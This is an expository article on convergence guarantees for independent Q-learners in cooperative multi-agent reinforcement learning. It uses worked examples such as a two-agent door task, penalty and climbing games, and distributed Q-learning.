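# Can independent learners be proved to reach the optimal joint policy in stochastic multi-agent environments?

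## Several learners with one reward who cannot see each other's actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, and in its cooperative form they all receive the same reward.

A learner that keeps an estimate for every combination of the agents' actions soon needs too much memory, since ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million combinations in every state. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguishes joint-action learners, which estimate the value of combinations and so have to see what the others did, from independent learners, which keep estimates only for their own actions. An independent learner in the group of ten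 stores five numbers per state. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) mentions a real example, a "smart surface" that steers a small object with jets of air. All the valve controllers get the object's position from an overhead camera, and each learns from that position and its own valve, ignoring the other valves.

The obstacle to proving that such learners reach the optimal joint policy is that each agent's environment contains the other agents, which are also learning. Classical reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, one whose rules do not change. *Independent learning in stochastic games*, by Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, calls the classical framework inappropriate for multi-agent learning for this reason.

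### The stochastic team

A stochastic team has a finite set of states, N agents, and a finite set of actions for each agent. At every time step, all agents act simultaneously, with agent i choosing aᵢ, to form the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N). The environment then moves from state s to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and every agent receives the same reward. In *Best Possible Q-Learning*, Jiang and Lu (2023) write this reward as R(s, s′), a function of the current and next states. Other papers let it depend on the state and the joint action, and those from control theory usually minimise costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

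A policy is one agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a joint policy is a list of all the agents' policies. Its value from a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the agents follow it from there. A joint policy is optimal if no other has a higher value from any state. Every stochastic team has one, because a controller who chose for all the agents would face a one-agent problem. A finite problem of that kind always has an optimal policy that uses neither memory nor randomness.

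### The door task, with two equilibria and one optimum

Two agents stand before a closed door, and each chooses A or B without seeing the other's choice. If both choose A, the door opens with probability 0.9. If both choose B, it opens with probability 0.6. If they differ, it stays shut. The task has three states: the start, an "open" state that pays reward 1 on arrival, and a "shut" state that pays 0. The attempt then ends and the agents begin a new one at the start. (Some proofs need a process that never ends. Let the agents then walk back to the start from either outcome, whatever they do. This adds the same amount to the value of every joint action and leaves their order alone.)

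The reward comes with the first move, so the value of each joint action is simply its chance of success.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 0.6 |

A best reply is a policy that is optimal for one agent while the others' policies stay fixed, and an equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best reply. A,A and B,B are both equilibria, since an agent who switches alone lowers the reward to 0, from 0.9 and 0.6 respectively. Only A,A is optimal, and reaching it from B,B requires both agents to switch at the same time, because neither gains by switching first. In a third equilibrium, each agent plays A at random with probability 0.4, and the door opens 36 per cent of the time, less often than in either of the others.

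Claus and Boutilier use the same structure, a two-by-two game with a better and a worse matching pair, to show that an equilibrium need not be optimal. An optimal joint policy is always an equilibrium, because an agent who could improve on it alone would improve the whole team's result. But an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. Yongacoglu and colleagues give a repeated game in which the reward is −a when both agents play their first action, a when both play their second and −a − 1 when they differ, where a > 0. Both matching pairs are equilibria, and their values differ by 2a/(1 − γ), which is 200 when a = 10 and γ = 0.9. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) includes this problem in its list of coordination problems, under the name Pareto-selection.

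### Q-learning and the fixed law behind its proof

The joint Q-value of a joint action is the long-run reward of taking it now and playing optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next joint actions a′. In the door task the four joint Q-values at the start are the four numbers in the table. An agent that knew them could pick out A,A at once. An independent learner instead keeps individual Q-values Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), one for each of its own actions, so in the door task it has two numbers.

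It learns them with Q-learning. After taking action aᵢ in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent replaces its old estimate by a weighted average:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α [r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, b)],

where b ranges over its own actions and the step size α lies between 0 and 1. Take α = 0.1 and an estimate of 0.5 for A. A success raises the estimate to 0.55 and a failure lowers it to 0.45. (The attempt ends there, so the term with γ is zero.)

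For a single agent, Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal values. The theorem explicitly assumes that rewards are bounded, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, that the step sizes for each state and action have an infinite sum while their squares have a finite sum, and that the estimates are stored in a table with one entry per state and action. The model itself also assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action and do not change over time.

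Their proof uses that condition in its last step. They imagine each experience (state, action, reward, next state) written on a card, with the cards stacked in order and the initial estimates on the bottom card. A player then plays a game with the first n cards. To take action a in state s, the player goes down from the top until a card shows the same state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to that card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with the cards below it. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. Watkins and Dayan show that the estimates after n steps are exactly the optimal values of this card game. They then show that, as the stack grows, the game's transition probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real process, so its optimal values do too. This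 last step works only because all the cards for one state and action are drawn from the same distribution. If that distribution changes as cards are added, there is no single real process for the card game to approach.

### How a teammate's learning moves the transition probabilities

Suppose that, in state s, the other agents choose the combination a₋ᵢ with probability π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s). The subscript −i stands for everyone except agent i. Everyone acts at once, so with separate sources of randomness the others' choice does not depend on aᵢ. Adding up over everything they might do gives the chances of each next state as agent i experiences them:

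Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s),

with the sum over all combinations a₋ᵢ. These are the induced transition probabilities. The environment's own law P never changes, but π₋ᵢ is a factor in every term, so Pᵢ changes whenever a teammate changes its policy. This change is what the literature calls non-stationarity.

In the door task, let p be the probability that the teammate plays A. Playing A then opens the door with probability 0.9p, and playing B opens it with probability 0.6(1 − p).

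| Teammate's probability of A | Door opens if the agent plays A | Door opens if the agent plays B | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.12 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | either |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.48 | B |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | B |

The door is the same in every row, but when the teammate drifts from p = 0.5 to p = 0.2, the value of A falls from 0.45 to 0.18 and A goes from the better action to the worse one. Old experience also misleads the agent. If it collects half its samples of A while the teammate plays A with probability 0.8 and half after that probability has dropped to 0.2, the plain average comes out near 0.45. That is the value of A against a teammate who plays A with probability 0.5, which this teammate never did.

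If the teammates keep their policies constant, Pᵢ is fixed, agent i faces an ordinary one-agent problem, and Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies. Arslan and Yüksel (2015) make this point in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* and add that when everyone learns at once there is no reason to expect convergence in general, though it may still occur in teams. When a teammate is learning, Pᵢ can change over time, and it can also depend on the history as well as the present state and action, because agent i's earlier actions helped shape the experience that produced the teammate's current policy. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* gives formal conditions under which this dependence on history occurs.

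### Four things that "converges" can mean

Yongacoglu and colleagues (2019) and Jiang and Lu (2023) each claimed the first guarantee that independent learners reach the optimum when state changes are random. The later claim is too strong, since the 2019 theorem already covers random state changes. But the two theorems guarantee different things, and much confusion in this field comes from the word "converges".

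Convergence can mean that each agent's Q-values settle. Jiang and Lu prove this for a modified update, under which Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) converges to the joint Q-value of aᵢ combined with the teammates' best actions. Each update multiplies the gap to this limit by at most γ. In the door task the limits are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so both agents choose A. But convergence of the values guarantees good joint play only if there is a single optimal joint policy. If B,B also opened the door with probability 0.9, both of an agent's values would converge to 0.9, and two agents breaking the tie with separate coin tosses would mismatch half the time. Jiang and Lu need an extra mechanism for such ties.

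Convergence can also mean that, with probability 1, the agents eventually stop changing their policies. Arslan and Yüksel prove this for a method whose learning periods are long enough. They also prove a weaker statement, that the probability of being at an equilibrium in period k tends to 1. This is weaker because agents can keep leaving equilibrium even as the chance of doing so tends to 0. Suppose they leave in period k with probability 1/k, independently each time. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma they keep leaving forever with probability 1. If the probability were 1/k² instead, the sum would be finite and they would eventually stop leaving.

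Arslan and Yüksel's theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach, so a team that settles on B,B in the door task satisfies it. The newest work in this line, *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026), again proves convergence to an equilibrium, but among policies that keep exploring. The result holds for a class of games that includes all stochastic teams. Its worked example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is not a team. In that example, the speed at which agents revise their policies changes how often they reach each equilibrium. Slower revision can favour the cooperative or the competitive equilibrium, depending on the payoffs.

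Under the third kind of guarantee, the joint policy is, in the long run, optimal at any given time with probability at least 1 − ε, for an ε that the designer picks in advance. The main theorem of Yongacoglu and colleagues has this form. The joint policy does not have to settle. With ε = 0.05, the team in the door task would be at A,A at least 95 per cent of the time but could keep switching to B,B or to a mismatch for ever.

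Finally, a proof may bound regret, the total shortfall against a benchmark since learning began. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, take the best equilibrium as the benchmark, which in a team is the optimal joint policy. In the door task, a team loses 0.3 on each attempt at B,B and 0.9 on each mismatch. A team that makes 10 mismatches and 20 attempts at B,B, and otherwise plays A,A, has a regret of 15 after 1,000 attempts. A team that always plays B,B has a regret of 300, which keeps growing in proportion to the number of attempts. Kiremitci and colleagues prove that expected regret grows at most logarithmically, apart from approximation terms that depend on how the agents explore. Logarithmic growth is more demanding than the 1 − ε guarantee in one respect, because any constant chance of a mismatch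 makes regret grow linearly. At a 5 per cent chance, the team loses an average of 0.045 per attempt.

### What an "independent" learner may know

The meaning of "independent" varies considerably. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) uses the strictest definition, under which agents may not share actions, experiences or network parameters during or after training. Most proofs still give the agents some additional help.

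Nearly all of these results assume that every agent sees the full state. Arslan and Yüksel let each agent see the present and past states. Jiang and Lu assume the full state in their analysis, though they also run their algorithm on tasks where agents see less. This is a strong assumption, and much of what depends on it no longer holds when each agent sees only its own part of the state.

Each agent also sees the reward, which in a team gives information about the teammates' actions. An agent that plays A in the door task and succeeds can infer that its teammate played A. Failure is less informative. If the teammate plays A half the time, a failure after A comes from a mismatch with probability 0.5/0.55, about 91 per cent, and otherwise from bad luck. An agent may not know that the reward is shared, though, and Arslan and Yüksel's agents do not even know that other agents exist.

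Yet those agents have a common clock. Their method divides time into stretches in which every agent keeps its policy fixed, and the stretches begin and end together. The algorithm of Yongacoglu and colleagues likewise uses stretches whose lengths are "common to all". Each theorem also assumes that every agent runs the same algorithm, though individual settings, such as how often an agent experiments, may differ. A designer has to arrange both the shared timing and the shared algorithm beforehand. The guarantees don't cover a teammate running some other program, such as one that alternates between A and B on its own schedule.

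Some papers give the agents a random signal. The agents of Kiremitci and colleagues each broadcast one random bit per round, which breaks the strict rule against exchanging information. *Kant-Q* (2026), a method for symmetric games, has a variant in which the agents agree on a random seed before play and so always explore with the same action. On the door task, this eliminates mismatches, so each agent sees A succeed 90 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, and ordinary Q-learning finds the optimum. The formula for Pᵢ above no longer holds, because the teammate's choice is now correlated with the agent's own. The shared seed works only if both agents label their actions the same way. If A and B were swapped for one of them, the seed would produce only mismatches. Play stays uniformly random throughout training, so the values settle but the policy does not.

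| Work | Granted beyond the state and the agent's own reward | What the theorem delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Arslan and Yüksel | common clock | policy settles at an equilibrium |
| Yongacoglu and colleagues | common clock | optimal with probability at least 1 − ε in the long run |
| Jiang and Lu | common clock (in the tabular version) | values settle; optimal play if the optimum is unique |
| Kiremitci and colleagues | one bit per agent per round | logarithmic expected regret against the best equilibrium |
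| *Kant-Q*, shared exploration | common random seed | values settle; play stays random during training |

Whether independent learners provably reach the optimal joint policy therefore depends partly on which items in this list a paper grants. The methods of Arslan and Yüksel and of Yongacoglu and colleagues give their agents the same information and the same clock, but the first reaches an equilibrium and the second reaches the optimum. They differ in how an agent changes its policy when a period ends.

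## Plain independent Q-learning and the equilibria where it settles

In independent Q-learning, each agent applies the ordinary Q-learning update after every step, without dividing learning into periods, while its teammates do the same. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Tan used such learners as a benchmark and found that on joint tasks, agents working in partnership could do much better, though the partners sometimes learned slowly at first.

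Tan's agents were hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter saw only the nearest prey within a limited distance. In the joint task, a capture needed two hunters on or next to the same prey. Independent hunters learned to run straight at a prey. They caught it if they happened to chase the same one, and otherwise both received a penalty, so their results kept fluctuating during training. Hunters that could also see their partner's position had far more situations to learn about and learned more slowly at first, but they soon overtook the independent ones. The comparison does not separate the effect of a changing teammate from the effect of missing information, because the better hunters also saw more of the state.

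The games of Claus and Boutilier avoid that problem because they have only one state. In the simplest, two agents have two actions each and earn 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. If both always choose at random, each action earns 5 on average and neither agent has a reason to prefer one. Claus and Boutilier therefore made the agents favour the action with the higher estimate and choose less randomly over time. Small accidental differences then grow until the agents match. Over 100 trials, they ended at each matching pair about half the time. Agents that could see each other's actions learned only a little faster. They knew the value of all four combinations, but they weighted those values by how often the partner had played each action, which gives roughly the number an independent learner gets by averaging its rewards.

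### Relative overgeneralisation

This averaging does more harm when a mismatch brings a large penalty. For example, in one game each agent has three actions and the team earns the following rewards.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the partner plays action 1 with probability p. Action 1 is then worth 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12, and each of the others is worth −12p, so action 1 is better only if p > 0.375. A partner who chooses uniformly at random plays it only a third of the time. Action 1 then averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 and the others average −4, so both agents learn to play action 1 less, even though it is the only action that can earn 8. As each agent plays it less, action 1 becomes even worse for the other, and the team ends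 up with 0.

In this effect, called relative overgeneralisation, an agent prefers an action that does tolerably well with many of its teammates' choices to the action that belongs to the best combination. More exploration does not help here. Under ε-greedy exploration, an agent takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise takes its greedy action, the one with the highest estimate. A partner whose greedy action is 2 or 3 therefore plays action 1 with probability ε/3, which is at most 1/3 and so never reaches 0.375.

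In the door task the threshold is 0.4, and a random partner plays A half the time, which is above the threshold, so the agents keep A. But this result depends on how many other actions there are. If we add an action C that works exactly like B, any combination of B and C opens the door with probability 0.6. The best joint action is still A,A, but a random partner now plays A only a third of the time. A is then worth 0.30 while B and C are worth 0.40, so the agents give up A.

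Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty k in their penalty game. The agents receive 10 for a,a or c,c, 2 for b,b, the penalty k when one plays a and the other c, and 0 otherwise. Against a random partner, a averages (10 + k)/3 and b averages 2/3, so a does better only if k is above −8. In their experiments, with 100 trials per setting, the agents reached one of the two optimal pairs less often as the penalty grew.

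Matignon and colleagues describe a closely related problem called a shadowed equilibrium. An equilibrium is shadowed by another joint policy if an agent that deviates from it on its own can get less than the worst any agent can get by deviating alone from the other policy. With a negative k, a,a is shadowed by b,b, because an agent that deviates from a,a can get k, while one that deviates from b,b gets at least 0. The definition compares worst cases, whereas Q-learning responds to averages, so it doesn't cover the 3×3 game above, where an agent can get −12 by deviating from either 1,1 or 2,2.

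### The climbing game and an informal convergence argument

Claus and Boutilier's climbing game has two pure equilibria, a,a with 11 and b,b with 7.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 6 | 5 |

After some random play, both agents prefer c, the only action with a positive average, and the team earns 5. This is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 can do better with b while agent 1 keeps playing c. Agent 2 eventually learns this, which raises the reward to 6. Agent 1 then gains by switching to b as well, for a reward of 7. Both agents then stay with b, because switching to a alone brings a penalty of 30.

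Claus and Boutilier conclude from such examples that independent learners reach an equilibrium in repeated games with a shared reward. Their theorem keeps the single-agent conditions on step sizes and also assumes that every agent samples each of its actions infinitely often, always gives each action a positive probability, and explores with a probability that tends to zero. Under these conditions, the probability that the agents are playing a pure equilibrium tends to 1. They argue that agents leave an equilibrium only after many exploratory moves in close succession, which becomes less and less likely, while at any other joint action some agent eventually finds a better reply.

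Claus and Boutilier call this explanation somewhat informal, and it has a gap. Exploration has to fade fast enough that the agents rarely explore at the same moment, but slowly enough that each of them still samples the better reply often enough to notice it. The conditions leave open how fast it should fade relative to the step sizes. Claus and Boutilier also warn that the guarantee may be of little practical use in complicated games, because each move to a better reply takes longer than the last as exploration dies out. They write that little can be done to help independent learners reach the best equilibrium. Their own remedy, which favours actions with a high best-case value, needs the joint Q-values.

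### Why bad equilibria are stable

A recent theorem makes part of this picture rigorous. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, study ε-greedy Q-learners with a constant ε in any finite game, including those with random state changes and partial observations. They let the step size α become very small, so that the random ups and downs average out and each estimate follows a smooth path:

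dQᵢ(s, aᵢ)/dt = α νᵢ(s, aᵢ) [r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γ Σ Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) max Qᵢ(s′, b) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)].

Here r̄ᵢ is the average reward, νᵢ is the probability that the agent visits this state and action between two updates, and Pᵢ is the induced transition probability from the first section. The estimates stop changing when every bracket is zero. These conditions are the coupled Bellman equations. Each agent has its own set, and the sets are coupled because each agent's Pᵢ and r̄ᵢ depend on the actions the other agents choose from their own estimates.

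The theorem states that every strict solution, in which each agent has a single best action in every state, is asymptotically stable. Estimates that start close enough to such a solution stay close and converge to it. Let Δ be the smallest gap, over all agents and states, between the values of the best and second-best actions. If every estimate is within Δ/2 of its value at the solution, every agent's greedy actions are the same as at the solution. An ε-greedy teammate's behaviour depends on its estimates only through its greedy actions, so inside this region all policies are constant, Pᵢ stops changing, and each agent faces a stationary environment. The agents' equations then separate into ordinary one-agent problems with linear dynamics, which converge exponentially.

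The proof does not require the solution to be good. Geng and colleagues also show that if a joint policy is strictly best for each agent given the others' policies when there is no exploration, it remains a stable resting point for every small enough ε. In a team, this includes even poor equilibria, as long as any agent that deviates alone strictly lowers the reward.

At B,B in the door task, the partner plays A with probability ε/2, so B is worth 0.6(1 − ε/2) and A is worth 0.45ε. B is better as long as ε < 0.8. With ε = 0.1, the resting values are 0.57 for B and 0.045 for A, a gap of 0.525. If all four of the team's estimates are within 0.26 of these values, the averaged dynamics return the team to B,B. Only an exploration rate above 0.8 would move the team away from B,B, and agents that explore that much make little use of what they have learned.

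The theorem does not apply directly to the bad outcome in the 3×3 game because actions 2 and 3 are tied. Raising the reward for 2,2 from 0 to 0.1 breaks the tie and creates a strict, stable equilibrium worth 0.1, although the team could earn 8.

These resting points need not be equilibria of the original game, because agents adapt to teammates that explore. In the climbing game, suppose agent 2's greedy action is b. Agent 1's expected payoff is 7 − 44ε/3 from b and 6 − 7ε/3 from c, so b is better only if ε < 3/37, about 0.08. Similar calculations for the other steps of the climb show where it stops.

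| Exploration rate ε | Where the climb from c,c stops | Reward there without exploration | Equilibrium of the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.081 | b,b | 7 | yes |
| between 0.081 and 0.12 | agent 1 plays c, agent 2 plays b | 6 | no |
| above 0.12 | c,c | 5 | no |

With ε = 0.1, a common setting, the team stops one step short of the inferior equilibrium. The last step would expose agent 1 to the 30-point penalty when agent 2 occasionally tries a, and that risk outweighs the gain. The optimal pair a,a is also stable in all three rows, up to an ε of about 0.52, but the learners never get near it.

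### Basins, noise and cycles

The theorem describes what happens near a resting point but gives little information about which one the agents reach. That depends on their starting estimates, and small differences can change the outcome. The set of starting estimates that lead to a resting point is its basin of attraction. Suppose the agents in the door task begin with opposite preferences, agent 1 for A and agent 2 for B, with estimates of 0.5 for the favourite and 0 for the other action. Let ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Each agent earns little from its favourite and would do better by joining the other. On the averaged dynamics, agent 2 switches after about 220 attempts, before agent 1 would have switched at about 285, and the team goes to A,A. If the rewards and algorithm stay the same but agent 1's estimate for A starts at 0.2 and agent 2's estimate for B starts at 1, agent 1 switches after about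 230 attempts, before agent 2 would have switched at about 270, and the team goes to B,B.

Because real learners use a step size that is not vanishingly small, chance runs of rewards can push their estimates out of a basin. Geng and colleagues find that these fluctuations scale inversely with the square root of the batch size, the number of experiences averaged in each update. They tested this on the stag hunt, a game in which each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector gets 2. Starting from mutual defection, learners with smaller batches moved to cooperation sooner.

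Their formula for the rate of such escapes predicts that the learners spend more time cooperating in this game. The formula doesn't apply to teams, because its derivation assumes that a lone defector earns more than a lone cooperator, and in a team the two always earn the same. Even where it applies, escapes happen in both directions, so it gives only the long-run share of time the learners spend at the better equilibrium, without showing that they eventually stay there.

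The estimates may also fail to settle at any strict solution. In the donation game, a player can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b, and defection is always better for the individual. With b = 2, c = 1 and ε below about 0.29, Geng and colleagues find a second resting point besides mutual defection, where the two actions have equal estimates and the greedy action keeps flipping between them. It attracts learners that start with high enough estimates. The donation game is not a team game, but a similar failure is easy to construct in one. Suppose B,B also opened the door with probability 0.9, and two agents start with opposite favourites and mirrored estimates. They reach the switching point at the same moment and mismatch again, and the averaged equation preserves this symmetry. Random rewards would normally break it, but a proof of convergence would have to show this for every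 team.

### A study of drift on a grid

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) examined experimentally how much the induced probabilities change during training, using a grid world where all agents try to reach a single goal. The 19 conditions used grids 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells on a side, with 2 to 288 agents filling between 3 and 50 per cent of the cells. An agent lost 0.005 per step and earned 1 on reaching the goal. Training lasted up to 1,500 episodes, with 50 random seeds per condition.

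Yamaguchi measured coordination as the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal. As an indirect sign of drift in the induced transition probabilities, Yamaguchi used the variance of the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between a Q-learner's current estimate and the new target, r + γ max Q.

Both measures were good only on small, sparsely filled grids. On the 16-cell grid with 16 agents, joint arrivals increased smoothly over training. On the 24-cell grid with 18 agents, they rose and collapsed repeatedly. At higher densities the success rate fell towards zero. Yamaguchi divides the conditions into a coordinated, a fragile and a jammed regime, and attributes the boundary between them to drift. The three regimes disappeared when Yamaguchi removed the label identifying which agent the network was controlling, which Yamaguchi takes as evidence that drift comes from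 small differences between agents.

The collapse and recovery of coordination is a useful observation, but the evidence that drift causes it is weak. The error's variance also depends on exploration, the random starting situation and how well the network fits. The paper's main text reports less stable errors on larger grids, but its appendix reports larger variance on the small ones. The task's rules may also explain part of the fall in the success rate, because episodes stop once the accumulated reward reaches 0.8 times the number of agents, which in a large group can happen before the last agents arrive.

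The experiment without labels is also inconclusive. Yamaguchi reasons that no drift can build up because identical agents have identical induced transition probabilities, but those probabilities can still change over time. If both agents in the door task drift together from A towards B, their induced probabilities stay equal while the value of A falls for both. The experiment also covered only the two smaller grids.

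These agents are also not independent learners in the sense used here. They all train one shared network from one shared store of 100,000 past experiences, and each earns its own reward for arriving. Jiang and colleagues point out another problem, which is that old experiences in such a store come from transition probabilities that no longer hold. The study therefore illustrates how learning can go wrong in large groups, but it cannot test any of the theorems.

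### What can be proved for the plain method

Convergence can be fully proved when every agent chooses actions uniformly at random throughout training and takes its highest-valued action only afterwards. The teammates' policies then stay fixed during training, so the theorem of Watkins and Dayan applies to each agent separately. Each agent's estimates converge with probability 1 to the values of a best reply to random teammates.

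In the door task these values are highest for A, so both agents choose it and the team provably plays optimally. In the 3×3 game they are highest for actions 2 and 3, so the team provably gets 0 instead of 8. In the climbing game, agent 1's values for a, b and c are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, and agent 2's are −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Both choose c, which is not an equilibrium. So no theorem can guarantee that plain independent Q-learning reaches the optimal joint policy, or even an equilibrium, under every exploration rule that is good enough for a single agent.

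The theorem of Watkins and Dayan no longer applies when agents shift towards their better actions while still learning. Claus and Boutilier argue that the agents will plausibly reach an equilibrium if exploration fades at the right speed. With a small constant ε, the agents are not guaranteed to reach the optimum from every start, at least under the averaged dynamics, because a team that starts close enough to B,B stays there.

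If the agents hold their policies fixed for long stretches, as in Arslan and Yüksel, the team provably reaches an equilibrium, though it may be B,B. In the 3×3 game, the two penalties of −12 lower the average for action 1. An agent whose update kept only the best result of each action would instead value action 1 at 8 and the others at 0. This optimistic update is provably optimal when nothing in the environment is random.

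## Optimistic updates, proved optimal when nothing is random

In distributed Q-learning, unlike plain independent Q-learning, an agent raises an individual Q-value when it sees a better outcome and never lowers it. *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2000) introduced the method for teams in which nothing is random, so a joint action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state and reward. In such a team, if an action once did well in a state and now does badly there, the teammates must have chosen differently. The agent can ignore the bad result if it assumes they will learn their part.

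### An estimate that only goes up

After taking action aᵢ in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, agent i sets

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max { Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, b) },

where b ranges over its own actions. There is no step size, because a result that never varies needs no averaging. To take chance out of the door task, let A,A always pay 0.9 and B,B always pay 0.6. Both agents start with 0 for both actions. The first B,B raises both agents' value for B to 0.6, the first A,A raises their value for A to 0.9, and no mismatch can bring either value down again.

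The values have to start low because the update cannot lower a value that is too high. Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, in a survey of multi-agent reinforcement learning, give the conditions as non-negative rewards and starting values of 0. If every reward were negative, values that started at 0 would never change and the agents would learn nothing. A designer who knows the lowest possible reward can instead start every value at that reward divided by 1 − γ, which is the lowest possible discounted return over an infinite run.

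The agents no longer avoid actions because of penalties. In the climbing game, both agents value a at 11 and b at 7, and neither values c above 6, so both choose a and earn 11.

### The induction

Imagine an observer who sees every agent's action and keeps a full table of joint values Q(s, a), also starting at 0. After each step the observer overwrites the entry for the joint action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

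The claim is that at every moment, for every agent, state and action,

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = max Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the maximum runs over the others' combinations a₋ᵢ. Buşoniu and colleagues state this identity, and an induction over time steps proves it. At the start both sides are 0.

The induction requires that entries in the observer's table never decrease. Every entry starts at 0, which is at most its target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) because rewards are non-negative. Overwriting an entry with its target therefore never lowers the entry. Raising an entry never lowers any target, so every entry stays at or below its own target.

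Suppose that the identity holds and the agents take the joint action a in state s. Neither agent i's values nor the observer's entries change for agent i's other actions. The observer's entry for a becomes r + γ max Q(s′, a′). By the identity, the observer's largest entry in s′ equals agent i's largest value there, so the new entry is the number that agent i compares with its old estimate. Since the entry has not fallen, the new maximum over a₋ᵢ is the larger of the old maximum and the new entry. This is the agent's update, so the identity still holds after the step.

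The observer's table converges to the true joint Q-values because its largest error shrinks to at most γ times its former size each time every joint action has been tried again in every state. Each agent's Q-value for an action therefore converges to the joint Q-value of that action combined with the best actions its teammates could take.

When teammates change their policies, they change how often each combination of actions occurs. This would shift an average, but a maximum depends only on which combinations occur at all. The proof therefore allows the transition probabilities each agent faces to drift in any way, as long as the agents keep trying every joint action in every state. This condition is stronger than the single-agent one, which only requires each agent to keep trying its own actions.

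### Why ties do no harm

Correct values are not enough when several joint policies are optimal. If B,B also yields 0.9, for example, agents that break the tie independently at random can choose mismatched actions. Distributed Q-learning therefore also has each agent store a policy, which names one action per state. An agent replaces the stored action with the one it has just taken only if the update raised its highest value in that state. In the example, the first matching pair the agents try raises the highest value from 0 to 0.9, and each agent stores its action from that pair. The other pair later equals 0.9 without exceeding it, so neither agent changes its stored action.

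The rule works in general because, by the identity, agent i's highest value in a state is the observer's highest entry there, which is the same for every agent. This value therefore rises for all agents at the same step or for none, so the actions they store always form one joint action. Entries never fall, so that joint action keeps the highest entry in the state until another overtakes it. Once the table is accurate enough to put every suboptimal joint action below the best ones, the stored joint policy is optimal. In tasks with loops, the estimates can keep rising forever, and the agents may then keep switching together between equally good joint actions.

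In the version of the rule that Wei and Luke (2016) give in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, an agent changes its stored action only when that action no longer has the highest value, and then picks at random among the best. The two versions are equivalent because only one value changes per step. Only the action just taken can newly exceed the stored action's value, and it is then the only best action.

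Experiments with and without the rule fit this account. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (2007), ran the optimistic update alone on the penalty game with k = −100, where a,a and c,c are both optimal. The agents ended on an optimal pair in 50.6 per cent of 3,000 trials, about as often as if each had picked a or c at random. In a later survey by Matignon and colleagues, the full algorithm, which includes the rule, succeeded in every trial, though with different settings.

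The agents never see each other's actions, but they must all receive the same reward at the same step. Suppose agent 2 fails to register the reward from the first A,A, and B,B comes up next. Agent 1 has already stored A, but agent 2 now stores B. Neither will see a result better than 0.9, so their stored actions will never match.

### One lucky opening

In the original door task, where success is random, A and B each succeed eventually. Each one's value then jumps to 1 and never comes down, so the values don't reflect the difference between 0.9 and 0.6.

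The stored policy then depends on which pair opens the door first. If both agents explore by independently choosing A or B with equal probability, each attempt succeeds with A,A with probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and with B,B with probability 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The team therefore settles on A,A with probability 0.225/0.375 = 0.6 and on B,B with probability 0.4, and more experience doesn't change its choice. The value of B,B would still reach 1 even if it succeeded only once in a hundred attempts.

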